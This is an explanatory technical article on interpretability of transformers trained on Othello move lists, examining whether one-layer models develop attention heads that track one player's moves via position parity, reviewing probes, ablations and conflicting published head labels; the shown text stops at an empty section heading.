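# When interpretable attention patterns emerge in shallow transformers trained on games

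## What does a transformer trained on game moves receive, and how is its attention read?

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens, such as the words of a text, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The language models behind chatbots are transformers, and so are the much smaller models that researchers train on board games, where each token is a move and each sequence is a game. Transformers move information along the sequence by *attention*. At every position, units called attention heads take a weighted average of information from that position and the earlier ones. The table of a head's weights is its *attention pattern*.

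In models trained on games, some attention patterns are simple enough to read by eye. For example, a head may put most of its weight on one player's past moves and very little on the other's. Researchers have reported such heads in models with eight layers and in models with only one. A one-layer model should be the easiest place to study how such a head works and whether it does anything useful. Most of the evidence comes from one game, Othello.

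### The game and its record

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Four discs start in the centre, two of each colour, set diagonally. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, Black moves first, and every move must outflank at least one opposing disc. A move outflanks opposing discs when the new disc and another of the same colour enclose an unbroken line of them horizontally, vertically or diagonally. All the enclosed discs then flip to the mover's colour. A player forfeits a turn only when unable to outflank any disc. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

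The Federation's sample game opens with Black on C4, which flips the white disc on D4. White can answer on C3, E3 or C5, and picks C3, which flips D4 back. Suppose Black now plays D3 and White plays C5. Black's move turns D4 black once more. White's move flips two discs, the one on D5 and the one that Black placed on C4 at the start. As a training example, the whole episode is this:

C4, C3, D3, C5

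The list doesn't include the board, the disc colours, the rules or who made each move. D4 changed colour with each of the first three moves, but it can't appear in the list because the four centre squares are filled before play begins. C4 is in the list because Black played there, but the disc on it is white by the end. To know which fifth moves are legal, a reader has to work all of this out from the order of the square names.

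### OthelloGPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on lists of this kind and named it Othello-GPT (most later papers drop the hyphen). It has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, and it keeps a vector of 512 numbers at every position. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square outside the centre. Inside the model a square is only an index: A4 is word 4, B4 is word 12, H6 is word 58, and nothing in the numbering marks A4 and B4 as neighbours. Li and colleagues started from random weights, so whatever geometry the model ends up with, it has to pick up from the games. (They also use letters for rows and a mirror-image starting position, which makes their legal openings C5, D6, E3 and F4. Square names do not always carry over from one paper to the next.)

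The training set was 20 million synthetic games of legal but random moves. A full game has 60 moves. The model receives the first 59 and, after each one, outputs a probability for every possible next move. Training adjusts the weights to lower the *cross-entropy loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next move.

Random play settles what there is to learn. Suppose $k$ moves are legal at some point and the players choose among them evenly. The expected loss there is

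$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m\ \text{legal}} \log p(m),$$

and it reaches its minimum when $p(m) = 1/k$ for every legal move and zero for everything else. A brilliant move turns up in the data exactly as often as a blunder, so no preference between them can lower the loss. The trained model behaves accordingly. In Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a write-up of experiments on the same model, the log-probabilities of legal moves are nearly identical, around −2 in the games shown (about 13% each), while illegal moves sit around −11, or one in 60,000. This also helps with a small puzzle about the data. Li and colleagues describe sampling evenly from the finished games in the game tree, whereas Nanda describes an even choice among the legal moves at each turn. Those are different distributions, and the near-equal probabilities fit Nanda's description better.

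Li and colleagues checked whether the model's most likely move was legal. It was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they removed every game that opens on C5, about a quarter of the game tree, from the training data and tested on games that include it. They trained another copy on about 112,000 games by tournament players, who do try to win, and its error rate was 5.17%. The higher rate could come from having far less data, from the different kind of data, or from both.

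Scoring only the model's top choice is a lenient test, though. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up all the probability that OthelloGPT puts on illegal moves and found that the total grows as the game goes on, to 7.1% at move 58. The model is very good at choosing legal moves, but near the end of the game it is somewhat worse than its top-choice score suggests.

### One layer, step by step

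The standard vocabulary for describing a transformer's internal computation comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At C5, the last token of the four-move game above, the model has to predict Black's next move.

The model first looks up two learned vectors, one for the token C5 and one for its position, fourth in the sequence (the *positional embedding*), and adds them. The sum, $x_4$, is the start of the *residual stream* at that position, a running total to which every later component adds its output.

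Next come the heads. Each head turns the vector at the current position $i$ into a *query*, and the vector at every position $j$ up to and including $i$ into a *key*. Their dot product is the attention score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices and $d$ is the size of the query, 64 in OthelloGPT. (Elhage and colleagues leave out the division by $\sqrt d$, a constant that the matrices could absorb.) Positions after $i$ get no score at all, since otherwise the model could read off the answer. A *softmax* then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

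$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l\le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

As a made-up example, if a head at the fourth position scores C4 and D3 at 3 and C3 and C5 at 0, the weights are about 48% for each of Black's moves and 2% for each of White's. A modest difference in scores therefore produces a large difference in weights. Because the weights must sum to 1, a head always attends somewhere, even when nothing in the sequence is useful. At the first position, all the weight goes to that position itself.

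The weights then go into an average, which the head adds to the residual stream:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

The four matrices that define a head work in pairs. $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ is the *QK circuit*, which determines where the head attends. $W_O W_V$ is the *OV circuit*, which determines what the head copies from there and in what form. If we freeze the attention pattern, as Elhage and colleagues suggest as a thought experiment, the head's output is a linear function of its input. Because the two circuits are separate, heads with identical attention patterns can write completely different things.

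The *MLP* comes after the heads. It is a small two-step network (2,048 neurons in each layer of OthelloGPT) that processes the vector at each position separately. Because it is non-linear, it can respond to a combination of facts, whereas a head with a fixed pattern can only add things up. When a head averages evenly over twenty past moves, each move's signal shrinks to a twentieth of its original strength, and Nanda suggests that the MLP might scale the signal back up.

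In a deeper model the result goes on to the next layer, which repeats the procedure with its own weights. At the end, an output matrix turns the vector into one number per possible move, and a last softmax turns those into probabilities. (There is also a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which hardly affects the picture.)

In a one-layer model, everything that the prediction at the fourth position takes from C4, C3 and D3 has to arrive in one round of weighted averages, and no head can use another head's output. Elhage and colleagues showed that if one also removes the MLP, the model reduces to a table of statistics about single tokens and pairs, such as how much the current token and one earlier token raise or lower the odds of a third. One-layer Othello models normally keep their MLP, so they are not quite that limited.

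### Patterns, probes and interventions

Researchers have three main ways to examine such a model, and claims about these heads often turn on which one they used.

The easiest way to read a model's attention is to run the model on a game and print the attention weights as a triangular table, with a row for each position and a column for each position it can draw on. A head that follows one player appears as alternating stripes. The table can show where a head takes its information from in the games examined, but not what the head copies or whether the model's output depends on it.

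Attention patterns can mislead in two other ways. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. On a wider range of text, the same head also connected the two halves of split years, such as 1776, and the pieces of long words. Another head put 87% of its attention on the word "a" for no visible reason. An earlier head had written information about Zambia into the vector at that position, and the later head was partly matching that information. One-layer models avoid this second problem because, in the first layer, the vector at each position holds only its own token and its place in the sequence. They can still have the first problem, so clear stripes on a few sample games do not rule out a second function.

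A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on a frozen model's activations to read off some fact. For Othello, the fact is usually the state of each square. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) defines the probe for a square as $\mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$, where $W$ turns the 512 numbers in $x$ into three scores, one for each state the square can be in. A successful probe can show that the activations hold a fact in a form a linear map can extract, but not that the model uses it.

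A probe's accuracy also needs a baseline. By Li and colleagues' count, a probe that answered "empty" every time would be right about 53% of the time. A linear probe on the first layer of an *untrained* network got 73% of squares right, because the input already contains some of the answer. Whether a square is occupied depends only on whether its name has come up, and a weighted sum can compute that. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, formalize this by counting a representation as learned only if the same simple kind of probe fails on the raw data.

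An *intervention* goes further, and changes the activations in the middle of a run to see whether the output changes as predicted. Li and colleagues nudged the activations by gradient descent until a probe reported an altered board, then checked whether the model's moves were legal on that board. Nanda and colleagues do it by addition,

$$x' = x + \alpha\, p,$$

where $p$ is the probe's direction for the desired state of a square and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. *Ablation* is the blunter version. It removes a component, or replaces its output by a constant, to see what the model loses. In a variant called resample ablation, the replacement comes from a run on a different input.

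Interventions and ablations can show that a component or direction affects the output, but not that it is the model's only route to the answer, and failing to find an effect does not prove that there is none. Redundancy is a particular concern with OthelloGPT. Li and colleagues trained it with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and so encourages backups, and Nanda found signs of one component compensating when another changed. An intervention can also be too strong. In *MetaOthello*, a study of models trained on several variants of Othello, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) steer all eight layers at once and note that this may be too much.

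### Mine and yours

A model that predicts both players' moves in Othello can use a single rule for every turn if it labels each disc "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent). A legal move then always fits the same pattern: an empty square, then one or more of yours, then one of mine. With the black and white labels that people use, the model would need one rule for Black's turns, another for White's, and a way to switch between them. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) gives this reason for preferring the relative labels. Nanda, who arrived at them first, explains that flipping the colour of every disc turns Black's legal moves into White's.

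Nanda came to the idea through a neuron in OthelloGPT that responded when D1 was white and E2 was black on odd-numbered moves, and when the colors were reversed on even-numbered moves. The choice of labels matters because a linear probe can only form weighted sums. Let $c$ be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is, and let $o$ be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours". The disc is black exactly when the product $c \cdot o$ is +1, and no weighted sum of $c$ and $o$ equals their product. A linear probe for black and white can therefore do badly even when the activations hold complete information about the board in relative terms, as happened with OthelloGPT.

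Names for the labels vary. Hazineh and colleagues sometimes write "theirs" for "yours", and Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, use CURRENT and OPPONENT. From here on, *mine* always means the player about to move, so the most recent token is the opponent's move. This is easy to get backwards, since it feels natural to label the latest move *mine*. In the four-move game the labels are as follows.

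| Tokens so far | About to move | Mine | Yours |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | White | none | C4 |
| C4, C3 | Black | C4 | C3 |
| C4, C3, D3 | White | C3 | C4, D3 |
| C4, C3, D3, C5 | Black | C4, D3 | C3, C5 |

Each move's label switches between "mine" and "yours" every time the game advances by one move. Counting back from the current position, the tokens at distance 0, 2, 4 and so on are yours, and those at distance 1, 3, 5 and so on are mine, whichever colour is playing. If a game record omits a pass, two neighbouring tokens belong to the same player, and this count mislabels every move before the pass. Li and colleagues' 60-word vocabulary has no token for a pass, while Nanda gives a vocabulary of 61 that includes one, and Chawla and colleagues also count passing as a move.

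A *mine head* attends mostly to moves made by the player about to move, and a *yours head* attends mostly to the opponent's moves. Both terms refer to who *placed* a disc, which in Othello can differ from who owns it now. At the end of the four-move game, a mine head attends to C4 and D3, where Black placed discs. Black still owns the disc on D3, but White flipped the one on C4 with the last move.

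## Do attention heads that follow one player's moves appear in a one-layer Othello model?

They do in what seems to be the only published case, a one-layer, eight-head model whose attention patterns alternate between the two players on a sample game. This evidence is thin, and it is easier to judge by comparison with the 8-layer OthelloGPT, where researchers have studied these heads in more detail.

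### The heads in the 8-layer model

Nanda and colleagues describe the heads while investigating how OthelloGPT tracks empty squares. They took a sample of 4,569 partial games that included the move A4 and swapped A4 for a different move that kept the game legal. For each head in the first layer, they used a probe to measure how much the swap changed the probability that A4 was empty. They split the results by who had played A4, because some heads attend only to "my" moves and others only to "yours".

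Nanda and colleagues list heads 4 and 7 in the first layer as attending to "my" moves and heads 1, 3 and 8 as attending to "yours". Each of these heads alternates between even-numbered and odd-numbered positions, because the labels swap with every move. Nanda and colleagues took this as a further sign that the model works with mine and yours instead of black and white. They printed two of the patterns as examples and didn't sort the heads in the rest of the model.

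Hazineh and colleagues sorted the attention heads in a paper presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023. *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, a project report by the same three people (Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang), gives a fuller account. It sorts heads into four kinds, two of which are mine heads and yours heads, which it calls "my token" and "their token" heads. A *first-token head* attends only to the first move of the game, and a *last-token head* attends only to the latest move or the one before it.

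Heads that fit none of these four descriptions go into a leftover group. The report doesn't give the cut-off for assigning a head to a type. Across the whole synthetic dataset, 37.5% of first-layer heads are classified as "mine", 25% as "yours" and 37.5% as leftover. These are exactly three, two and three of the layer's eight heads, so each head apparently kept its type from game to game. First-token and last-token heads appear only in later layers.

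First-token heads may be idle. A head has to attend somewhere even when the move it tracks hasn't been played, and Chiu and colleagues mention the first token as a possible default. A clear example appears in *othello gpt 1* (2025), a write-up of experiments on an 8-layer model trained on a six-by-six board. One head in that model's third layer tracks the move D5 and attends to the first position until D5 is played. This head would also be hard to place in the four-way scheme, since it follows a single square regardless of which player took it.

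The two accounts of the first layer disagree. Nanda and colleagues list two mine heads and three yours heads, while Chiu and colleagues count three mine heads and two yours heads. Chiu and colleagues also give head 1 as an example of a mine head and head 4 as an example of a yours head, the reverse of Nanda and colleagues' labels. The two groups may have studied different models, because Nanda and colleagues used the weights Li and colleagues had released, and Chiu and colleagues say they trained theirs from scratch. In that case the reversal is a coincidence, because head numbers are arbitrary. The same reversal would appear if both groups had studied the same weights and one of them had counted the player who had just moved as "me".

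Both kinds of head can be checked on the diagonal of the attention table, where each position attends to itself. The latest move is always the opponent's, so a "yours" head, which follows the opponent's moves, should have a filled diagonal, and a "mine" head, which follows the current player's moves, should have an empty one.

### Scoring a head

Judging stripes by eye doesn't scale to many heads and many games, but the alternation is easy to turn into a number. At position $i$, add up the attention that goes to positions an even number of steps back (including zero), and subtract the attention that goes to positions an odd number of steps back:

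$$S_i = \sum_{\substack{j\le i\\ i-j\ \text{even}}} A_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{\substack{j\le i\\ i-j\ \text{odd}}} A_{ij}$$

Averaging $S_i$ over positions and games gives the head a score between −1 and +1. With Black to move, the made-up head from the four-move game put about 48% of its attention on each of Black's moves and 2% on each of White's, so it scores about −0.9 and is a mine head.

| Kind of head | Where the attention goes | Even-odd score |
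|---|---|---|
| Mine | 1, 3, 5 and so on steps back | close to −1 |
| Yours | 0, 2, 4 and so on steps back | close to +1 |
| First-token | the first move of the game | alternates between +1 and −1, so the average is near 0 |
| Last-token | the latest move, or the one before it | close to +1, or close to −1 |

The last row shows that the score cannot distinguish a head that attends only to the latest move from one that attends to all of the opponent's moves, since both get +1. Separating them also requires checking how widely the attention is spread.

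A head that attends more to recent moves can also get a positive score, even if it doesn't distinguish between the players. Suppose its attention halves with every step back, so the latest move gets a half, the one before it a quarter, and so on. The even steps, which include the latest move, then get two thirds of the attention and the odd steps one third, for a score of about +0.33. A moderately positive score is therefore weak evidence of a yours head. A strongly negative score is harder to get by accident, since the head has to skip the latest move.

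A later bachelor's project applied this score to every head in the 8-layer model and found that most of them are mine or yours heads, and that they typically attend less to moves further back. That preference for recent moves could partly explain some of the positive scores, but it cannot explain the negative ones.

### The small models and how well they play

To see what depth adds, Chiu and colleagues trained models with 1 to 8 layers, and either 1 or 8 heads in each, on more than 20 million random games. They then tested whether each model's predicted next moves were legal in 500 validation games, with 59 predictions per game and 29,500 in total.

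They report five legality rates: 94.9%, 98.6%, 99.7%, 99.6% and 99.9%. The smallest model, with one layer and one head, has the lowest rate. The list appears to run from small models to large ones. If so, the model with one layer and eight heads scored 98.6%, and the full model, with eight layers and eight heads, scored 99.9%. The report's text puts the larger models "over 99%", which doesn't quite fit the 98.6% figure. The difference between 99.7% and 99.6% is about 30 predictions, so it matters little which model got which.

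The smallest model made about 1,500 illegal predictions, the 98.6% model about 400, and the best model about 30. An untrained OthelloGPT picks a legal move only about 7% of the time, so even the smallest model has learned most of what this test measures. The test is lenient, though, because it scores only the model's top choice.

Chiu and colleagues suggest that the one-layer model may succeed by memorization. If so, it more likely memorized looser statistics, such as which squares tend to become playable after others, and a single layer is well suited to learning those. It can't have memorized whole games, because there are more than 24 million legal ways to play the first ten moves alone, and the validation games go on for another fifty.

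The one-head model can't have both a mine head and a yours head, but it still plays legally about 95% of the time, so that level of play doesn't require both. If the 98.6% figure does belong to the eight-head model, going from one head to eight removed more than two thirds of the illegal moves. Having separate heads for each player could explain the improvement, but so could any other use of the seven extra heads.

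### What probes find after the first layer

Chiu and colleagues also trained linear probes on every layer of every model to classify each square as mine, yours or empty. In the 8-layer model, the first-layer probe got 90.8% of squares right, compared with 75.7% for a probe that used black and white instead of mine and yours. They report that first-layer accuracy was similar in the models with 1, 4 and 8 layers, so additional layers seem to make little difference to how well the first layer represents the board.

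The probe's 90.8% accuracy is well above the 61.8% that Nanda and colleagues calculated for always naming the most likely state of each square at each point in the game. But about 47% of squares are empty on average (30 of 64, over the 59 positions of a full game), and it is easy to tell which ones from the list of moves. If the probe gets all the empty squares right, it must get about 83% of the occupied ones right, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

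These results are consistent with heads that collect each player's moves separately, since the player who placed a disc is a good first guess at its owner, but they don't show that such heads exist. The probe reads the activations after the whole layer has run, including the MLP, so it can't be used to separate the contributions of individual heads. Chiu and colleagues also tried and failed to change the one-layer model's predictions by editing the board state that the probe decodes.

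### The attention maps of the one-layer model

The direct evidence is a set of eight attention tables from the same sample game, one for each head of the one-layer model. Chiu and colleagues report that all eight alternate, and they single out two heads. Head 3, which they label a mine head, has an almost empty diagonal and stripes at the odd distances, while head 4, which they label a yours head, has a filled diagonal. Both labels are consistent with the diagonal check.

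Hazineh and colleagues also draw the attention of heads 3 and 4 on the board for the first 24 moves of the game, with darker squares for larger weights. Each head attends to about half of the discs placed, and the two heads attend to different halves. These drawings are weaker evidence about a one-layer model than the set of eight tables, because the researchers attribute the drawings to the 8-layer model in their paper and the tables to the one-layer model.

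A single game provides somewhat more evidence than it might seem to. For a game with 59 input moves, each head's table contains 1,770 weights, and the stripes have to repeat in row after row. This is unlikely to happen by chance in all eight heads. A one-layer model also has no earlier layer to prepare the pattern, so each head must produce it from only the tokens and their positions.

The patterns may not vary much between games either. The bachelor's project found an average variance of 0.0007 in the 8-layer model's attention weights across 200 games. But this corresponds to a typical deviation of about 0.026, which is large next to the average weight of about 0.033 in a 59-move table. Individual weights could still change a good deal from game to game, even if the stripes stay in place.

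### What the heads write

Chiu and colleagues examined the *eigenvalues* of each head's OV circuit to find out what the heads of the one-layer model do with the moves they attend to. An eigenvalue describes what a matrix does to a direction that it only stretches or reverses, and it is positive if the matrix preserves the direction and negative if it flips it. A head that copies tokens should have mostly positive eigenvalues. Chiu and colleagues expected no copying, because players can't move to an occupied square and a model that repeated earlier moves would predict illegal ones.

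About as many eigenvalues were positive as negative, which fits that expectation. But the eigenvalues also looked like those of a random matrix, and the report doesn't explain why.

The heads could still be writing useful information about the board. For example, a head could take the vector that means "this move was A4" and write a different vector that means "A4 is occupied". If the two vectors are at right angles, this conversion doesn't change the balance of positive and negative eigenvalues. Nanda and colleagues compared what the heads write with the probe's "empty" directions in the first layer of the 8-layer model. What the heads write for a played square points mostly away from the "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862 over the 60 squares (−1 would be exactly opposite). Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for a one-layer model.

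### What is missing

The claim that mine and yours heads "emerge" in one layer goes further than this evidence in several ways.

Chiu and colleagues describe all eight heads as alternating but label only two of them. They give no scores and no count of "mine" and "yours" heads, so it isn't clear how cleanly the other six separate the players. They classify three heads in the first layer of the 8-layer model as following neither player. It would be an interesting difference if each of the eight heads in the one-layer model followed one player, but a careful count might also show that some of them follow neither.

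These results come from one trained model. Training starts from random weights, so a second run might divide the work among the heads differently. Several runs would show whether mine and yours heads always appear, and in stable proportions.

There is also no untrained model for comparison. "Emerge" implies that the pattern was absent before training. It very likely was, because small random weights normally spread attention almost evenly, but checking would take only a few minutes.

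More games would also help show whether a head follows a player or only counts positions. In most games, the opponent's moves occupy every second position, so the two kinds of head would look the same. They would differ only in games where the record leaves out a pass. At that point, the stripes would shift if the head follows a player and continue unchanged if it only counts positions.

No replication of the one-layer maps seems to have appeared between 2024 and 2026. The closest result comes from a six-layer model. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained their own Othello model, with 128 numbers per position and 1.2 million parameters, and described a head in it that attends to the opponent's moves. This suggests that such heads don't depend on one particular set of weights or on the width of the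 original model, but it doesn't show whether they depend on depth.

Other recent work has also used deeper models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) uses six layers, and Cao and colleagues (November 2026) use the standard eight. Computing power can hardly be the obstacle to testing one layer. The standard model has 25.3 million parameters, and a one-layer model of the same width has about an eighth as many, so anyone with a single graphics card could train several and score every head on thousands of games.

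## How can one layer tell the two players' moves apart?

One layer can tell the two players' moves apart by whether their positions are odd or even. As long as nobody passes, Black makes the odd-numbered moves and White the even-numbered ones, so two moves belong to the same player exactly when their positions are both odd or both even. The positional embeddings already contain this information, and a first-layer head needs nothing else. Hazineh and colleagues point out that the model as a whole therefore plays White or Black depending on the length of its input.

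### Reading parity from the position

In the first layer, the vector at position $j$ is the sum of a token vector $t_j$ and a positional vector $p_j$. Writing $M$ for the QK circuit $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, the attention score splits into four parts:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\left(p_i^{\top} M p_j + p_i^{\top} M t_j + t_i^{\top} M p_j + t_i^{\top} M t_j\right)$$

The first part depends only on the two positions. If it outweighs the other three, the head has the same pattern in every game.

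For a worked example, suppose the positional vectors have a component $r$ along some direction that equals +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. Let the query and the key both read that component, so that the score is $2\,r_i r_j$. Two positions with the same parity then score +2 and two with different parity score −2. After six moves, three by each player, each of the opponent's moves (positions 2, 4 and 6) gets a weight of

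$$\frac{e^{2}}{3e^{2}+3e^{-2}} \approx 0.327,$$

and each move by the player about to move gets about 0.006. The opponent's moves receive about 98% of the attention in total, which makes this a yours head with an even-odd score of about 0.96. Reversing the sign of the key turns it into a mine head.

The 98% barely changes as the game goes on, because the two players' move counts grow together, but the weight on any single move shrinks to about 3.4% after 58 moves. The scores are also moderate. In OthelloGPT, where $\sqrt d$ is 8, they require a dot product of 16 between query and key.

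A mine-or-yours head needs both the query and the key to depend on parity. If only the key did, the head would attend to Black's moves or White's for the whole game, no matter who was about to move, and its attention table would show vertical stripes, with the same columns dark in every row. In a mine-or-yours head, the query also changes sign with each move, so the dark columns swap from one row to the next.

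A head can also put more weight on recent moves by adding a term to the score that grows with $j$. This term doesn't need to depend on the query's position, because adding the same amount to every score in a row doesn't change the softmax. The standard OthelloGPT can represent much more elaborate patterns. It has 59 positional vectors of 512 numbers each, and each head's queries have 64 numbers. If the positional vectors are linearly independent, one head could in principle give every pair of positions its own score.

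### Why even attention loses the players

The argument that one layer needs such a pattern follows from the equations and is not a published result.

Suppose every head attends evenly to all the moves so far. At position $i$, each head then writes

$$h_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j\le i} W_O W_V\, t_j \;+\; \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j\le i} W_O W_V\, p_j .$$

The first sum depends on which squares the players have used, regardless of order, and the second depends only on how many moves they have made. Neither sum shows which player took which square.

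In the four-move game C4, C3, D3, C5, swapping the first two tokens would assign C3 to Black and C4 to White. The swapped list isn't a legal game, but that doesn't affect the sums. The heads would write the same vectors, and the latest token and its position wouldn't change, so the MLP would receive the same input and the model would make the same prediction. Layer normalisation makes the two inputs differ slightly, because it rescales each $t_j + p_j$ by an amount that depends on the combination of token and position.

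The problem is most obvious at the end of a full game. After 59 moves, only one of the 60 playable squares is empty, so a head with even attention can write only 60 different vectors, one for each possible empty square. But the two players could have divided the other 59 squares between them in an enormous number of ways.

Attention spread evenly over the moves is enough to find the empty squares, though. Nanda and colleagues tested how well a probe separates empty from filled squares in OthelloGPT. The probe was right 76.8% of the time on the input to the first layer and 98.9% of the time after that layer's attention heads, before the MLP had run.

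To record who played a square, a model has to combine the token with the parity of its position. The OV circuit can't do this on its own because it is linear and passes on $t_j$ and $p_j$ as separate terms. A head can do it by giving odd and even positions different attention weights, which multiplies each token's vector by a number that depends on who moved.

Two heads with opposite preferences can therefore record both players' moves, as long as they write different things, such as vectors in different directions or the same vector with opposite signs. If a mine head and a yours head had the same OV circuit, their outputs would add up to almost exactly what even attention produces. With the weights from the worked example, each move would get 0.327 from one head and 0.006 from the other, whoever made it. So opposed stripes in an attention table don't show that the model distinguishes the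 two players' moves.

A single head can also be enough if its preference is moderate. For example, it might give the moves of the player about to move three times the weight of the opponent's. After six moves, each square taken by the player about to move would then leave a trace of 0.25, each square taken by the opponent would leave 0.083, and each empty square would leave zero. The MLP can tell these three levels apart. With the 98% preference, the levels would be 0.327, 0.006 and zero, so the opponent's squares would look almost empty.

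A drawback of using one head is that the levels shrink as the game goes on. After 58 moves, the same three-to-one head gives 0.026 to each of one player's squares and 0.009 to each of the other's. Even the larger value is well below the 0.083 that marked an opponent's square after six moves, so the MLP can't use a fixed cut-off. It has to take the length of the game into account, which is possible because it receives the positional embedding.

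This could explain how the one-layer, one-head model plays legally about 95% of the time. If so, its only head should have a clear preference for one player, but a weaker one than a typical mine or yours head in a larger model, because a three-to-one preference gives an even-odd score of only about 0.5 in absolute value. The head's attention pattern would test this, but nobody seems to have published it.

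### What trained models show

The study that comes closest to observing the parity mechanism is by He and colleagues, who analyzed a six-layer Othello model. They used *sparse dictionary learning*, which trains a small network to rewrite each component's output as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large set. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so it can be expanded into a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. Ranking the pairs shows which ones contribute most to the score.

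They applied this to a large attention score between tokens 14 and 13 in a second-layer head. The main contributors at token 13 were its positional embedding and two first-layer features, all of which marked it as a White move. At token 14, the main contributors were its positional embedding and another first-layer feature, which marked it as a Black move. He and colleagues say that the head attends to the opponent's moves, but they count the player who has just moved as "me". This report calls it a mine head because it attends one step back, to a move by the player about to move.

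A one-layer model has no earlier features, so its heads would have to rely on the positional part alone. The decomposition also explains only one score at a time, but a score of +2 attracts attention only if the other scores in its row are lower. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explain the scores' relative strengths. They also present their circuits as case studies on particular inputs, although they describe this head's behaviour as fairly universal.

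The best description of the first layer is in two research notes behind the post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. One of them, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, describes which earlier moves the first-layer heads of the 8-layer OthelloGPT attend to. Counting from 1, heads 1 and 8 attend to every other move starting one step back, and head 7 to every other move starting two steps back. Head 3 concentrates on the move one step back, and head 4 on the move two steps back.

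These distances help to resolve the disagreement over which first-layer heads are mine heads and which are yours heads.

| First-layer heads | Distances in the research note | Label from Nanda and colleagues | Label from Hazineh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 8 | odd | "yours" | head 1 is "mine"; three such heads in all |
| 4, 7 | even | "my" | head 4 is "theirs"; two such heads in all |
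| 2, 5, 6 | not given | not listed | three heads left over |

(The note's closing summary puts head 6 among the even-distance heads and leaves out head 7, which looks like a slip.)

The three accounts agree on the grouping and differ only in names. Nanda and colleagues treat Black as "mine" at odd timesteps. If they count timesteps from 1, Black has just moved at those points, so "mine" means the player who has just moved. With the labels used here, the first layer has three mine heads and two yours heads. Two separately trained models would be unlikely to match this closely, so Hazineh and colleagues probably examined the released weights as well.

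The note also complicates the diagonal check, because a yours head that starts two steps back skips the latest move and so has an empty diagonal, like a mine head. The model loses little by skipping that move, since the latest token is already in the residual stream. For nearly every playable square, the note identifies a neuron in the first MLP that fires when someone has just played there. In the cases it examines, the signal comes from the token itself, with little contribution from the heads.

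The second note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, incidentally shows what heads 2, 5 and 6 can do. It follows a first-layer neuron that fires when A4 has just been played and B4 hasn't been played yet. Across 50 games, these three heads supplied the information about B4. The note describes their attention as "relatively constant", apparently meaning it is spread fairly evenly over the earlier moves, and finds that the signal comes from the B4 token. This fits the argument about even attention, since the neuron's firing depends on whether B4 is filled but not on who filled it.

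If parity sets the pattern, the pattern should hardly change from one game to the next. The first note reports that the patterns looked similar in other games. The low variance in the bachelor's project also suggests this, but it is an average over all eight layers. Later heads can respond to the state of the board, so the average doesn't show how constant the first layer is. If the first layer's scores depended only on position, its variance would be exactly zero.

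The 8-layer model trained on a six-by-six board, whose training games contained no passes, provides more direct evidence that positional vectors carry parity. Its learned vectors appeared to separate odd from even positions. They were also more alike for nearby positions than for distant ones, which would help a head to favour recent moves. A probe could tell odd from even positions with 100% accuracy from the middle of the first layer to the seventh. But the original positional vectors were no longer recognisable by the third layer, so the model seems to re-encode parity in another form early on.

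The head that follows D5 in that model responds to a feature meaning "D5 was just played" rather than to parity, so its pattern changes from game to game. Nobody seems to have published a comparable analysis of the one-layer Othello model's weights, although one exists for a one-layer tic-tac-toe model.

### Passes

Parity stops working when the record omits a pass, because a head that relies on it then assigns every move before the pass to the wrong player. If the record omitted two passes, the head would misassign only the moves between them.

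A first-layer head can't repair this. The ratio between the weights it gives to two earlier positions $j$ and $l$ is

$$\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{il}} = e^{\,s_{ij}-s_{il}},$$

which depends only on the tokens and positions at $i$, $j$ and $l$. Whether someone passed in between doesn't enter into it. The stripes would therefore continue unchanged through an unrecorded pass, apart from any weak clues in the tokens themselves. A later layer could in principle notice the pass, but only after working out enough of the board to see that a player had no legal move.

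An unrecorded pass could cause this problem in the standard model as Li and colleagues describe it, but no study seems to have checked what the model's heads do in games with such a pass. The usual probes wouldn't reveal an error, because Nanda and colleagues also set their "mine" and "yours" labels by whether the timestep is odd or even. After an unrecorded pass, the labels would be wrong in the same way as the heads. A test would need labels based on who actually moved.

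Giving the pass its own token solves the problem because the tokens then alternate strictly between the players. Zhang (2026) does this for a six-layer model of six-by-six Othello in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*. A start token at the front shifts every position by one but preserves the alternation.

### Rotary positions

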